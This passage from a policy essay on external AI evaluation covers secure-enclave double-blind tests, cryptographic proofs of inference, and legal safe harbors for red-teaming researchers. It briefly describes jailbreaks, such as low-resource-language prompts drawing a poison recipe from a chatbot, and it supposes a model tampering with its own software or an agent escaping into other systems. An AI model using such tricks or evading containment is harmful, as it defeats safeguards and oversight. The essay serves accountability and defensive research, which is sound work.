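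That argument is a better reason to start with voluntary agreements than to rely on them alone. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, this work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. Voluntary access suits both aims, because developers benefit when testers find flaws that developers can fix. It works less well when a finding could delay a valuable product, which is when the public most needs an independent assessment.

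Part of the remedy needs no new law. A memorandum could give the institute the final version of the safeguards a fixed number of days before launch, and the right to say publicly whether it had retested a reported flaw. Readers learned that the last test of GPT-5.5 was missing and could take that into account. But for most American models that CAISI has tested, the public does not know what the testers found or whether anyone checked the fixes.

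## Testing a model inside a secure enclave

Ordinary remote testing exposes the evaluator's questions to the developer, while testing on a classified network can require the developer to give up control of the model's weights. A secure enclave is computing hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. The developer can send the weights there and the evaluator can send the questions, and after the test both receive only the result.

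Developers have usually protected outside evaluators' test questions with contracts and promises not to log them. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because leaks can be accidental. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test material, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that such leaks inflate larger models' scores more. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Giving evaluators the weights would prevent these leaks, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

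### How an enclave keeps a secret

The operator of an ordinary computer can read its memory and pretend to run one program while running another. Enclaves guard against both with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

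Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, then destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so a cloud company that removed the memory chips or the disk would find only scrambled data. According to *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, early versions such as Intel's SGX protected single processes, and their limited memory made machine learning difficult. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large models, to offer this kind of protection.

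Measurement guards against a substituted program. As each layer of software loads, the previous layer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The chip signs the list of fingerprints to produce an attestation. The person checking the attestation supplies a random number for the chip to include, so a dishonest operator can't reuse an old one. The enclave also adds a new public key to the attestation, which ensures that the visitor's encrypted connection ends inside that enclave.

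A fingerprint shows that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not what the software does. To learn that, the visitor needs public source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. The visitor, or an expert the visitor trusts, can then read the code, compile it and compare the result's fingerprint with the enclave's. If the two differ, the visitor sends nothing.

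Both parties still have to trust the chip manufacturer to some extent. Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of software on Intel and AMD chips because the source code is secret, and the whole scheme fails if the secret keys burned into the chip leak. But the software in these layers is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one evaluator.

The fingerprints also have to cover everything that affects the program, which is easy to get wrong. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of an enclave system that runs AI features for WhatsApp. The review found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken its fingerprints, so a malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used such a file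 to make the enclave load hostile code without changing the fingerprints.

### When both sides have secrets

This protects a single customer from a cloud company, but an evaluator and a developer also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them sets up an enclave running a short public program that takes in both balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation before sending their balances.

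This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But a developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, as may an evaluator's code for scoring the answers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, as long as a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions. These are basic operations from public software libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which can't send anything over a network. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the developer's hidden code won't leak the questions, without knowing what that code computes.

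Suppose Marlow, the invented evaluator, wants to test Arden's model with 500 secret questions. The two agree on the purpose of the test, and each prepares its files. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for working on data that its owner won't share. The renter can switch the machine off but has no other special powers. Each side requests an attestation and compares it with the fingerprints it expects.

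If their programs have to fit together closely, Arden can first upload a fake model and Marlow fake questions to test their code. Both then upload the real material over encrypted connections. Each reads the visible parts of the other's code, confirms that the hidden parts passed the check, and approves the run. Nothing runs until both have approved. The enclave puts Marlow's questions to Arden's model and sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, perhaps only Marlow. Then it shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key, so any data left on the machine is unreadable.

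### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early version that OpenMined tried in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Nobody had to risk a real secret, because Anthropic used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of its own models, and UK AISI used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would not normally allow for a secret model.

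With everyone on the same call, the group took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare, approve and run the test. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The group spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The group suggested that future versions include an indicator like the padlock in a web browser, so that users could see at a glance that the technical checks had passed. Charnock and colleagues point out that it is also inconvenient for all parties to have to be online at the same time.

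### Two secret tests of Gemini

The first tests with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. Google announced them on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit where Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works. Singapore's AI safety institute followed. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google calls "frontier class", although it is the small, cheap version of a model family released in 2025.

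| | OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | AVERI and MLCommons, 2026 | Singapore's institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test material | Five public biology items | Unused questions from the AILuminate benchmark | Private questions designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore |
| Location of the enclave | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud | Google's cloud |
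| Real secrets | None | Weights and questions | Weights and questions |

AVERI's questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed the questions before, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave combined an Intel processor with one H100. AVERI encrypted the questions, and its own staff judged the answers after AVERI decrypted them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

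The technical paper and the announcements from Google and OpenMined report that the method worked but give no scores. They don't state how often Gemini gave a harmful answer or how many questions the evaluators asked. This omission is forgivable in a trial of a new method, but the need to keep the weights and questions secret doesn't explain it, because a failure rate for each type of harm would have revealed neither.

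### How much AVERI still had to trust Google

The paper was written mostly by employees of Google and OpenMined, which built the system, but it is open about the system's gaps. Running Gemini with only public functions would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect all of Google's code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds, because each uses a private signing key. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

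These gaps matter because Google ran the cloud and also owned the model, so it was the party from which the evaluators most needed to hide their questions. The usual argument for an enclave, that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it, is less reassuring in that case. AVERI got useful protection against accidents, such as a stored log that later ends up in training data, but much less against deliberate cheating by Google. This is probably still better than a promise not to log anything, though weaker than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. Running the next test on another company's cloud, as in 2024, and having someone else verify the attestation would help, but the uninspected code would be harder to deal with.

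Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could contain a dangerous model during a hacking test, because if the model tampered with its own software, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. This is doubtful for the design they describe. The chip takes fingerprints as the software loads, so a later change could go unnoticed unless the system kept taking them.

An enclave slows computing by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. For example, the security firm NCC Group (2025) planned 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, another Google system built on protected hardware: 21 for the architecture, 64 for selected components and 15 for a public summary. Few evaluators could do that much work for every model. But if developers used the same enclave software, evaluators could share one thorough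 review and check only what was new.

### Thirteen processors for a trillion weights

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a machine with a single H100, which has 80 GB of memory. Frontier models are already growing beyond trillions of weights, according to Trask and colleagues. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB, so the weights alone would need thirteen H100s. That would leave only 40 GB for working memory, which holds data such as the model's intermediate calculations and its record of each conversation. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone would need 25 H100s.

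Chips with more memory reduce these numbers, but a large model will still need several chips that constantly exchange data, so the system has to encrypt that traffic and attest every processor. The group that ran the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal proprietary details even if nobody can read the messages. Even naming the machine may give rivals a rough upper limit on the model's size. Trask and colleagues leave large clusters to future work.

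Developers don't all use the same AI chips. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic considers both chips with built-in protection and designs that connect a protected ordinary processor to an AI chip. An evaluator comparing several companies' models may therefore have to review several kinds of enclave.

### What an enclave can't replace

An enclave works best when both sides can write the question as a program in advance. Much of what evaluators have learned by other means didn't start with a question defined in advance. For example, METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training, and embedded evaluators pick up concerns in conversation. In an enclave, an investigator who noticed something odd would need a new program and a new approval for each step. Enclave access also doesn't let investigators interview the employee who knows why a test went wrong.

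Training records are a partial exception. The millionaires' program could have helped Redwood Research with the number that OpenAI wouldn't disclose. OpenAI could have entered the size of its training run, Redwood could have entered a threshold, and the enclave could have reported only which was larger. The attestation would have shown that the comparison ran correctly, but not that OpenAI had entered the right number, so someone would still have had to check that number against the training logs.

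Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights Google loaded were the ones its customers use. Google had little reason to cheat in a small pilot without published scores, but a developer whose product launch depended on the result would have more.

Hiding the questions from the developer can make flaws harder to fix, as classifying the results can. A developer that sees neither questions nor answers can't fix a flaw until the evaluator reveals some of them, and those questions are then no longer secret. The evaluator could set aside a few questions to reveal. The developer also can't monitor the conversations for misuse, which is a concern if the enclave holds a model with reduced safeguards. Reviewing the evaluator's code beforehand may not show what the questions ask for.

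The parties therefore still need a contract that settles who may run which tests, how often, who receives the results and what they may publish. Software can enforce some of these terms. In the 2024 trial, the researcher submitted each program with rules for its inputs, its outputs and the conditions under which it could run. But while enclaves protect secrets well, they do little to stop a developer from withdrawing access, because the developer can refuse to approve a program or, if it rents the machine, switch the machine off.

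### Monitored access to private data

These pilots grew out of structured transparency, a framework Trask and others published in 2020. It aims to let people learn an agreed fact from private information without learning anything else. It has five parts: keeping the inputs private, preventing anyone from working backward from the result to the inputs, checking that the inputs are genuine, checking that the agreed program produced the result, and controlling who can approve or change the arrangement. The Gemini pilots did the least on the third part, checking that the inputs were genuine.

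A data owner can pursue the same aim without an enclave, through a monitored interface. An outside researcher writes an analysis program using made-up data. The owner reviews the program, runs it on the real data and returns the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 trial of this kind of access, in which OpenMined and the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study data on which videos the site showed people. Twitter and LinkedIn took part in similar trials. OpenMined and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI later showed that outside evaluators could query a non-public AI training dataset without seeing the sensitive data. EU platform law also provides for researchers to work with private data in secure environments.

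This approach suits training data and other records better than it suits secret tests. It needs no special hardware, and a researcher can ask many different questions. But the owner has to spend staff time on every request and can see what the researcher is looking for. The researcher also has to trust the owner to run the program honestly on the real data.

### Proving which model gave an answer

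Cryptographic proofs can reduce that need for trust. A company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then supply a proof with each answer that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes such a system, FlashProve, which uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that reveals nothing except that the statement is true. A customer could use it to detect a routing service that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who altered an answer. Anthropic also suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

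Cryptographic proofs of inference used to be impractical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) reports that existing systems could take hundreds of seconds per query even for models with billions of weights. FlashProve is much faster, handling 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, proving a random 1% of answers would still raise a company's computing costs by about 70 to 95%.

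| Method | Does it hide the questions from the developer? | Whom or what the evaluator has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the developer's hidden code is safe | The chip manufacturer and whoever verifies the attestation | Legal agreements and code review |
| Monitored interface | No | The owner's staff, who run the program | Staff time for every request |
| Proof such as FlashProve | No | The proof system and the software that implements it | 70 to 95 times the computing |

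According to *Sable* (2026), which presents another proof system, FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, starting from weights compressed to four bits each. The proof applies to that version, which may not give exactly the same answers as the model a company normally serves. Each request's proof takes up about 18.8 MB. The proof checker Lean has verified the protocol, but the programs that implement it have had only ordinary testing. The WhatsApp review showed that serious faults can arise when engineers implement a sound design.

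*Sable* is designed for open-weight models. Each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove the need for a whole-number copy of the model by proving answers from models as companies run them. In calibration on five models, the system never rejected a correct calculation.

These proofs would probably be most useful to an evaluator for checking whether customers are getting the same weights that were tested. An enclave could record a cryptographic commitment to the weights during the test, and the evaluator could later request proofs for a sample of the public service's answers. The developer would also have to commit to the filters around the model, because it could weaken a filter without changing the weights. The proofs do not hide test questions from the company that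 computes the answers, and a valid proof does not show that an answer is safe.

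## Protecting researchers who have no agreement

Contracts, office visits, government testing and enclaves all require the developer's consent. But outsiders also find serious flaws without asking anyone. Researchers have discovered, for example, that a request in a language with little online text can get past safeguards that would stop it in English. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list many such discoveries and point out that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

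Suppose Arden, the invented developer, sells a chatbot to the public. Okoye, a university researcher with an ordinary paid account, finds that the translation trick makes the chatbot explain how to prepare a poison. Okoye hasn't signed an NDA or seen any trade secrets, but almost every test prompt broke Arden's terms.

### Losing the account, or facing a lawsuit

Arden's easiest response is to suspend the account. It can do this without going to court and may not have to give a reason. Okoye would then lose the account for all other research too. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but kept most of the details private to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized.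 The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

The paper's evidence doesn't establish how common this is, because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which left out anyone too worried to start testing. The paper also reports that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. But most outside testing focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Llama was popular partly because researchers could download the weights, so nobody could suspend them for testing it. Other companies' closed models got less attention.

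Arden could also sue Okoye for breach of contract. It would probably win little, since contract damages generally compensate for a loss, and a flaw reported privately causes hardly any. Okoye has more reason to worry about the cost of defending the lawsuit. Midjourney warned users in its terms at the time that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

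### When breaking the rules becomes hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, many of Okoye's prompts could be federal crimes.

The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to search as part of his job. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the act covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they may already obtain.

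A paying customer is authorized to use Arden's chatbot, so asking it for a poison recipe would break the terms of service but probably not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Extracting another customer's conversations might well break both. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized or whether that takes a technical barrier. Longpre and colleagues also warn that the law on adversarial attacks against AI models is complicated.

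In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that continuing to use a website after its owner has expressly revoked permission can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although breaking the site's terms does not by itself do so. Opening a second account to finish the study may therefore be legally riskier for Okoye than the research that got the first one suspended.

Federal prosecutors are unlikely to pursue Okoye. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, they should not charge people for good-faith security research. Such research must test, investigate or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to improve security or safety. A company can still sue, and the department can change the policy.

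The Justice Department's policy on whom to prosecute also may not cover all AI research. The flaws that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session were plainly security flaws, but a chatbot that gives biased medical advice may have none. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), told the White House science office that people who test AI for such harms remain exposed to legal risk. It had already urged the department to extend the policy to them. The department was revising its vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*, but that would not by itself change the rules on whom to prosecute.

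### The anti-circumvention rule

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote it in 1998 to address the copying of films and software. A chatbot also runs on copyrighted software, so researchers feared that defeating its safeguards or its login system might violate Section 1201.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study whether generative AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material. Opponents replied that the wording was broad enough to include Blu-ray players, and that the researchers had not specified which technical measures they needed to bypass.

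The Librarian refused the exemption. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Register concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that the decision was not a judgment on the merits of the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register and the Librarian both thought Congress should look at the subject.

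The researchers did not get an exemption, but the Copyright Office's reasoning helped them somewhat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the office's view that jailbreak prompts, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and opening new accounts do not by themselves violate section 1201. A court hearing Arden's lawsuit could disagree, and an exemption would have protected researchers for three years even if it did. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which advises the Register, agreed that section 1201 did not apply to most of the activities but thought that some prompts might violate it. It believed the academics who said the law deterred them, and it supported an exemption. According to HackerOne, the Justice Department also supported one, at least for research on bias.

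The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the existing exemption for good-faith security research. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* states that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. Security researchers would then keep their protection until October 2030. Petitions for new exemptions were due in August 2026, and supporters of the proposals now under review have until December 7 to submit evidence. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* attributes the 2024 refusal partly to a lack of evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. Deterrence is hard to prove because researchers seldom leave a record of projects they drop.

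### Two promises a developer could make

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue or threaten anyone who tests a model in good faith and follows the company's published rules. The company would declare the research "authorized" under the hacking law. Because that law applies only to conduct that lacks authorization, the declaration might also help the researcher against a prosecutor. The company would also give up claims under section 1201, waive any conflicting terms of service for the research, and speak up for the researcher if someone else sued.

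In return, Okoye would have to test only the systems the rules allow, report flaws promptly, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Okoye could not disrupt the service or damage data. If another customer's conversation appeared, Okoye would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. The protection would cover research on any model behavior, including behavior the usage policy forbids.

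Under the proposal, the company also could not be the only judge of good faith. Okoye could defend the research in court by showing that it followed the rules. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "sole discretion" to judge good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed them could have lost the protection afterward.

A company cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. In some countries, for example, generating certain images is a crime even as a test. Longpre and colleagues want governments to write their own safe harbors for such cases.

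The second commitment is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. It is the more useful one for most researchers, because a company is much more likely to close an account than to sue. It is also harder to keep, because a filter can detect a request for a poison recipe but can't identify who sent it or why. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already served as a go-between for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts first but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with an independent reviewer, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers.

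Advance approval would spare researchers an interruption to their work, but a company could approve only friendly institutions. Anyone can appeal, though they might lose weeks of work waiting for a decision. A company could reasonably offer both advance approval and appeals.

### Telling everyone who has the same flaw

Longpre and others followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what should happen after someone finds a flaw. In software, the settled practice is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, to help companies reproduce them and decide which are urgent. It also recommends that developers run disclosure programs that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and include legal safe harbors.

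Its third proposal is shared infrastructure for passing reports to every company affected. AI companies need this because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If Okoye tells only Arden, publication after the 90 days will give attackers a method that still works against Arden's rivals. But Okoye may hesitate to send every rival a report that amounts to a confession. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a good rule for this in its bug bounty. Before it passes a report to another affected company, it notifies the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action. It reveals the researcher's name only with written permission.

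The 90-day period also suits some AI flaws poorly, because retraining a model may only make a bad answer rarer, whereas a programmer can often remove a software bug completely. Okoye could deal with this by publishing how often the trick worked and in which languages, while withholding the prompts.

### What companies have adopted

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor from security research to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

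In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that any company can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. They can also display a banner on their HackerOne profile. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the framework is meant to cover research on AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the framework because it earns money when companies invite testing, but the framework does fill a gap.

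The table compares the 2024 proposal with terms that Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 and those that CyberScoop reported in 2026. Companies may have since changed the terms found in 2024.

| Clause | The 2024 proposal | Developers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Any behavior of the model | OpenAI, 2024: security and academic research on model safety. Meta, 2024: security only. Anthropic, 2026: testing solely to identify a reportable vulnerability |
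| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Meta and Anthropic, 2024: the company alone |
| Suspended accounts | Appeal, and reinstatement of genuine researchers | 2024: evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney |
| Publication | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | Anthropic, 2026: no disclosure without notice from the company, which says it asks only to coordinate the timing |

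Anthropic's policy allows researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. The rule makes sense for ordinary software, where one successful break-in is enough proof and a second only adds risk. It works poorly for research on a model's behavior, because a single dangerous answer could be a fluke and Okoye might need hundreds of attempts to estimate how often the safeguards fail.

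OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers have permission, so they don't need a safe harbor. But OpenAI vets the applicants, commissions the work and decides who does it, so the network is a poor substitute for researchers who choose their own questions.

### Would attackers claim to be researchers?

Companies can fairly object that anyone they catch extracting weapons instructions will claim to have been doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, which others can check afterward. Someone who kept the flaw secret, sold it or used it would not qualify, and their conduct would remain as illegal as before.

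Software companies have accepted this reasoning for years. IBM's safe harbor policy (2025) defines good-faith research almost exactly as the Justice Department does, and requires that the research avoid harm to both IBM and the public. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guide for security programs, excludes research done for extortion and advises both sides to settle disagreements over good faith by looking at common practice in the field.

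In the best-known abuse of a bug bounty, two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers in 2016 and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Both hackers still pleaded guilty in 2019, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief over the cover-up. One case can't show how often people abuse these programs, but here prosecutors recognized extortion even though Uber had called it research.

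The comparison with software supports the legal safe harbor better than the technical one. A criminal gains little from a promise not to sue good-faith researchers and would have trouble proving that it applied. Protecting an account from suspension is riskier because the model's answers can themselves be dangerous. If someone obtains a working recipe for a weapon, a finding of bad faith three months later comes too late. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer would be justified in requiring advance approval through an institution. For research on bias, privacy or copyright, suspending accounts only after clear evidence of misuse would carry little risk.

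Refusing all protection also has a drawback. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A ban matters little to attackers, who can open accounts under false names, but a university researcher works under a real name and may need the same account for years.

### What a safe harbor can't open

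A safe harbor lets Okoye test what any customer can access. It gives no right to see an unreleased model, a version with reduced safeguards, training records or a hidden chain of thought. It would not have helped Redwood Research learn the size of OpenAI's training run. Even a fully protected researcher may be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The company can also change the model during a study.

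Longpre and colleagues recognize this limit. They describe the technical safe harbor as a precondition for broader research access, and they also want companies to offer earlier and deeper access. Okoye would still have one advantage over many evaluators with contracts, having promised no confidentiality beyond the disclosure period, and could publish after it ends without Arden's approval.

Evaluators who have a contract can still benefit from safe-harbor terms. Charnock and colleagues list legal protections among the terms to settle before an embedded assessment begins. A contract that authorizes named people to use named systems on certain dates also makes it clearer when someone has exceeded their access. If Marlow, the evaluator in the earlier example, opened the wrong database by mistake, Arden could call it unauthorized access. GitHub promises not to pursue "accidental or good faith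 violations" of its bug bounty policy, and Marlow could ask for similar wording, with a duty to stop and report the mistake immediately.

But Arden can't authorize Marlow to enter anyone else's computers. If an AI agent under test escapes into another company's systems, that company can still sue. The contract's liability terms determine who pays, but Marlow should also ask Arden to confirm publicly that it authorized the test.

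The protection should also continue after the contract ends. UK AISI could not properly test OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 before release. An evaluator in that position may want to try its old jailbreak on the public product, but doing so could break the terms of service and get its account closed. Its confidentiality agreement might also stop it from publishing the result, because it learned the jailbreak during confidential work. A short clause could solve both problems by letting the evaluator retest any released version through an ordinary account and report whether the flaw is still there.

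## How drug regulators review trade secrets

Okoye can test only what Arden already sells, and Marlow sees only what Arden agrees to show. A drug company has much less choice, because it can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined its confidential data and approved the drug. The FDA's reviewers therefore see far more than any AI evaluator has seen, but most of what they read stays secret.

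### What the company has to hand over

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an NDA* lists what a company must include in a new drug application (the "NDA" of the title). The company must report every study of the drug that it sponsored, and anything else relevant that it has learned from any source. If it abandoned a controlled trial, it must still include the plan and a brief description of the results. It must also supply data on each patient in the main trials, and the individual case form for everyone who died during a study or left because of an adverse event.

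The application also explains how to make the drug, including the method of synthesis and the production record for a commercial batch. This information would be very valuable to a competitor. On request, the company sends samples large enough for the FDA's laboratories to repeat every test three times.

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill often lack the equivalent of those samples, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Such evaluators also can't easily tell what is missing. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. The rule on abandoned trials addresses selective reporting, because a drug company that ran six trials can't submit only the two that worked.

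### How reviewers check it

According to the FDA, a team of doctors, chemists, statisticians and other specialists decides whether it agrees with the company's conclusions. An old handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes how a medical reviewer may rerun the analysis on a group of patients that the company did not examine separately, or disagree with the company about which patients to count. If the result changes, the reviewer is likely to ask a statistician to redo the analysis too.

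The FDA also checks that the data are real. Its inspectors visit trial sites and compare the forms sent to the company with medical records and laboratory results. They look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data, according to another FDA page. Reviewers often spent half or more of their time on the validity of the data, according to an older estimate from the National Academies. By comparison, when METR published its 2025 review, it had completed one staff interview to check Anthropic's written answers.

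Regulators who reanalyze trial data can find problems that journals miss. RAPS's *Experts recommend increased visibility* describes a cancer treatment whose published results did not make clear the FDA's concerns about deaths linked to treatment delays and adverse reactions. The researchers who raised the case see a pattern of trials meeting their main goal before the FDA finds serious risks or flaws in the underlying data. They hand-picked their examples, so the pattern may be less common than they suggest, but peer reviewers seldom get the patient-level data needed to find such problems.

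FDA inspectors also visit factories before and after approval. In the United States, they usually arrive unannounced for routine inspections, and refusing them entry is an offense. The FDA has often given foreign factories advance notice, but it said in 2025 that it would do so less often.

At the end of the review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it won't. The company can then fix the problems, ask for a hearing or withdraw. A drug company that doesn't give reviewers enough evidence may therefore face a longer review or get no approval. By contrast, when OpenAI withheld the size of its training run, Redwood Research had to guess, and OpenAI's models stayed on sale.

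### Who else may see the secrets

The main secrecy rule, 21 U.S.C. 331(j), makes it a crime for anyone to reveal, or use for personal advantage, a trade secret about a method or process that the FDA obtained through its main regulatory powers. The rule allows disclosure to the FDA's parent department and in court cases under the same law, and it does not let the agency withhold information from Congress.

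The FDA defines a trade secret more narrowly than the Defend Trade Secrets Act does. Under 21 CFR 20.61, a trade secret must be a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is directly related to making the product. Other valuable business information that companies customarily keep private counts as "confidential commercial information". The FDA withholds both from the public under Exemption 4, but it can share confidential commercial information with more people.

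Under the FDA's definition, an AI model's training recipe is plainly a trade secret, and the size of its training run probably is too. The rate at which the finished model deceives its users is not, because it describes what the product does rather than how the company makes it. A contract that used this definition would make it harder for Arden to call a bad test result a trade secret.

| Who wants to see the data | What the FDA may share | Main conditions |
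|---|---|---|
| Outside advisers | Whatever they need for their work with the FDA | The same secrecy rules as FDA employees |
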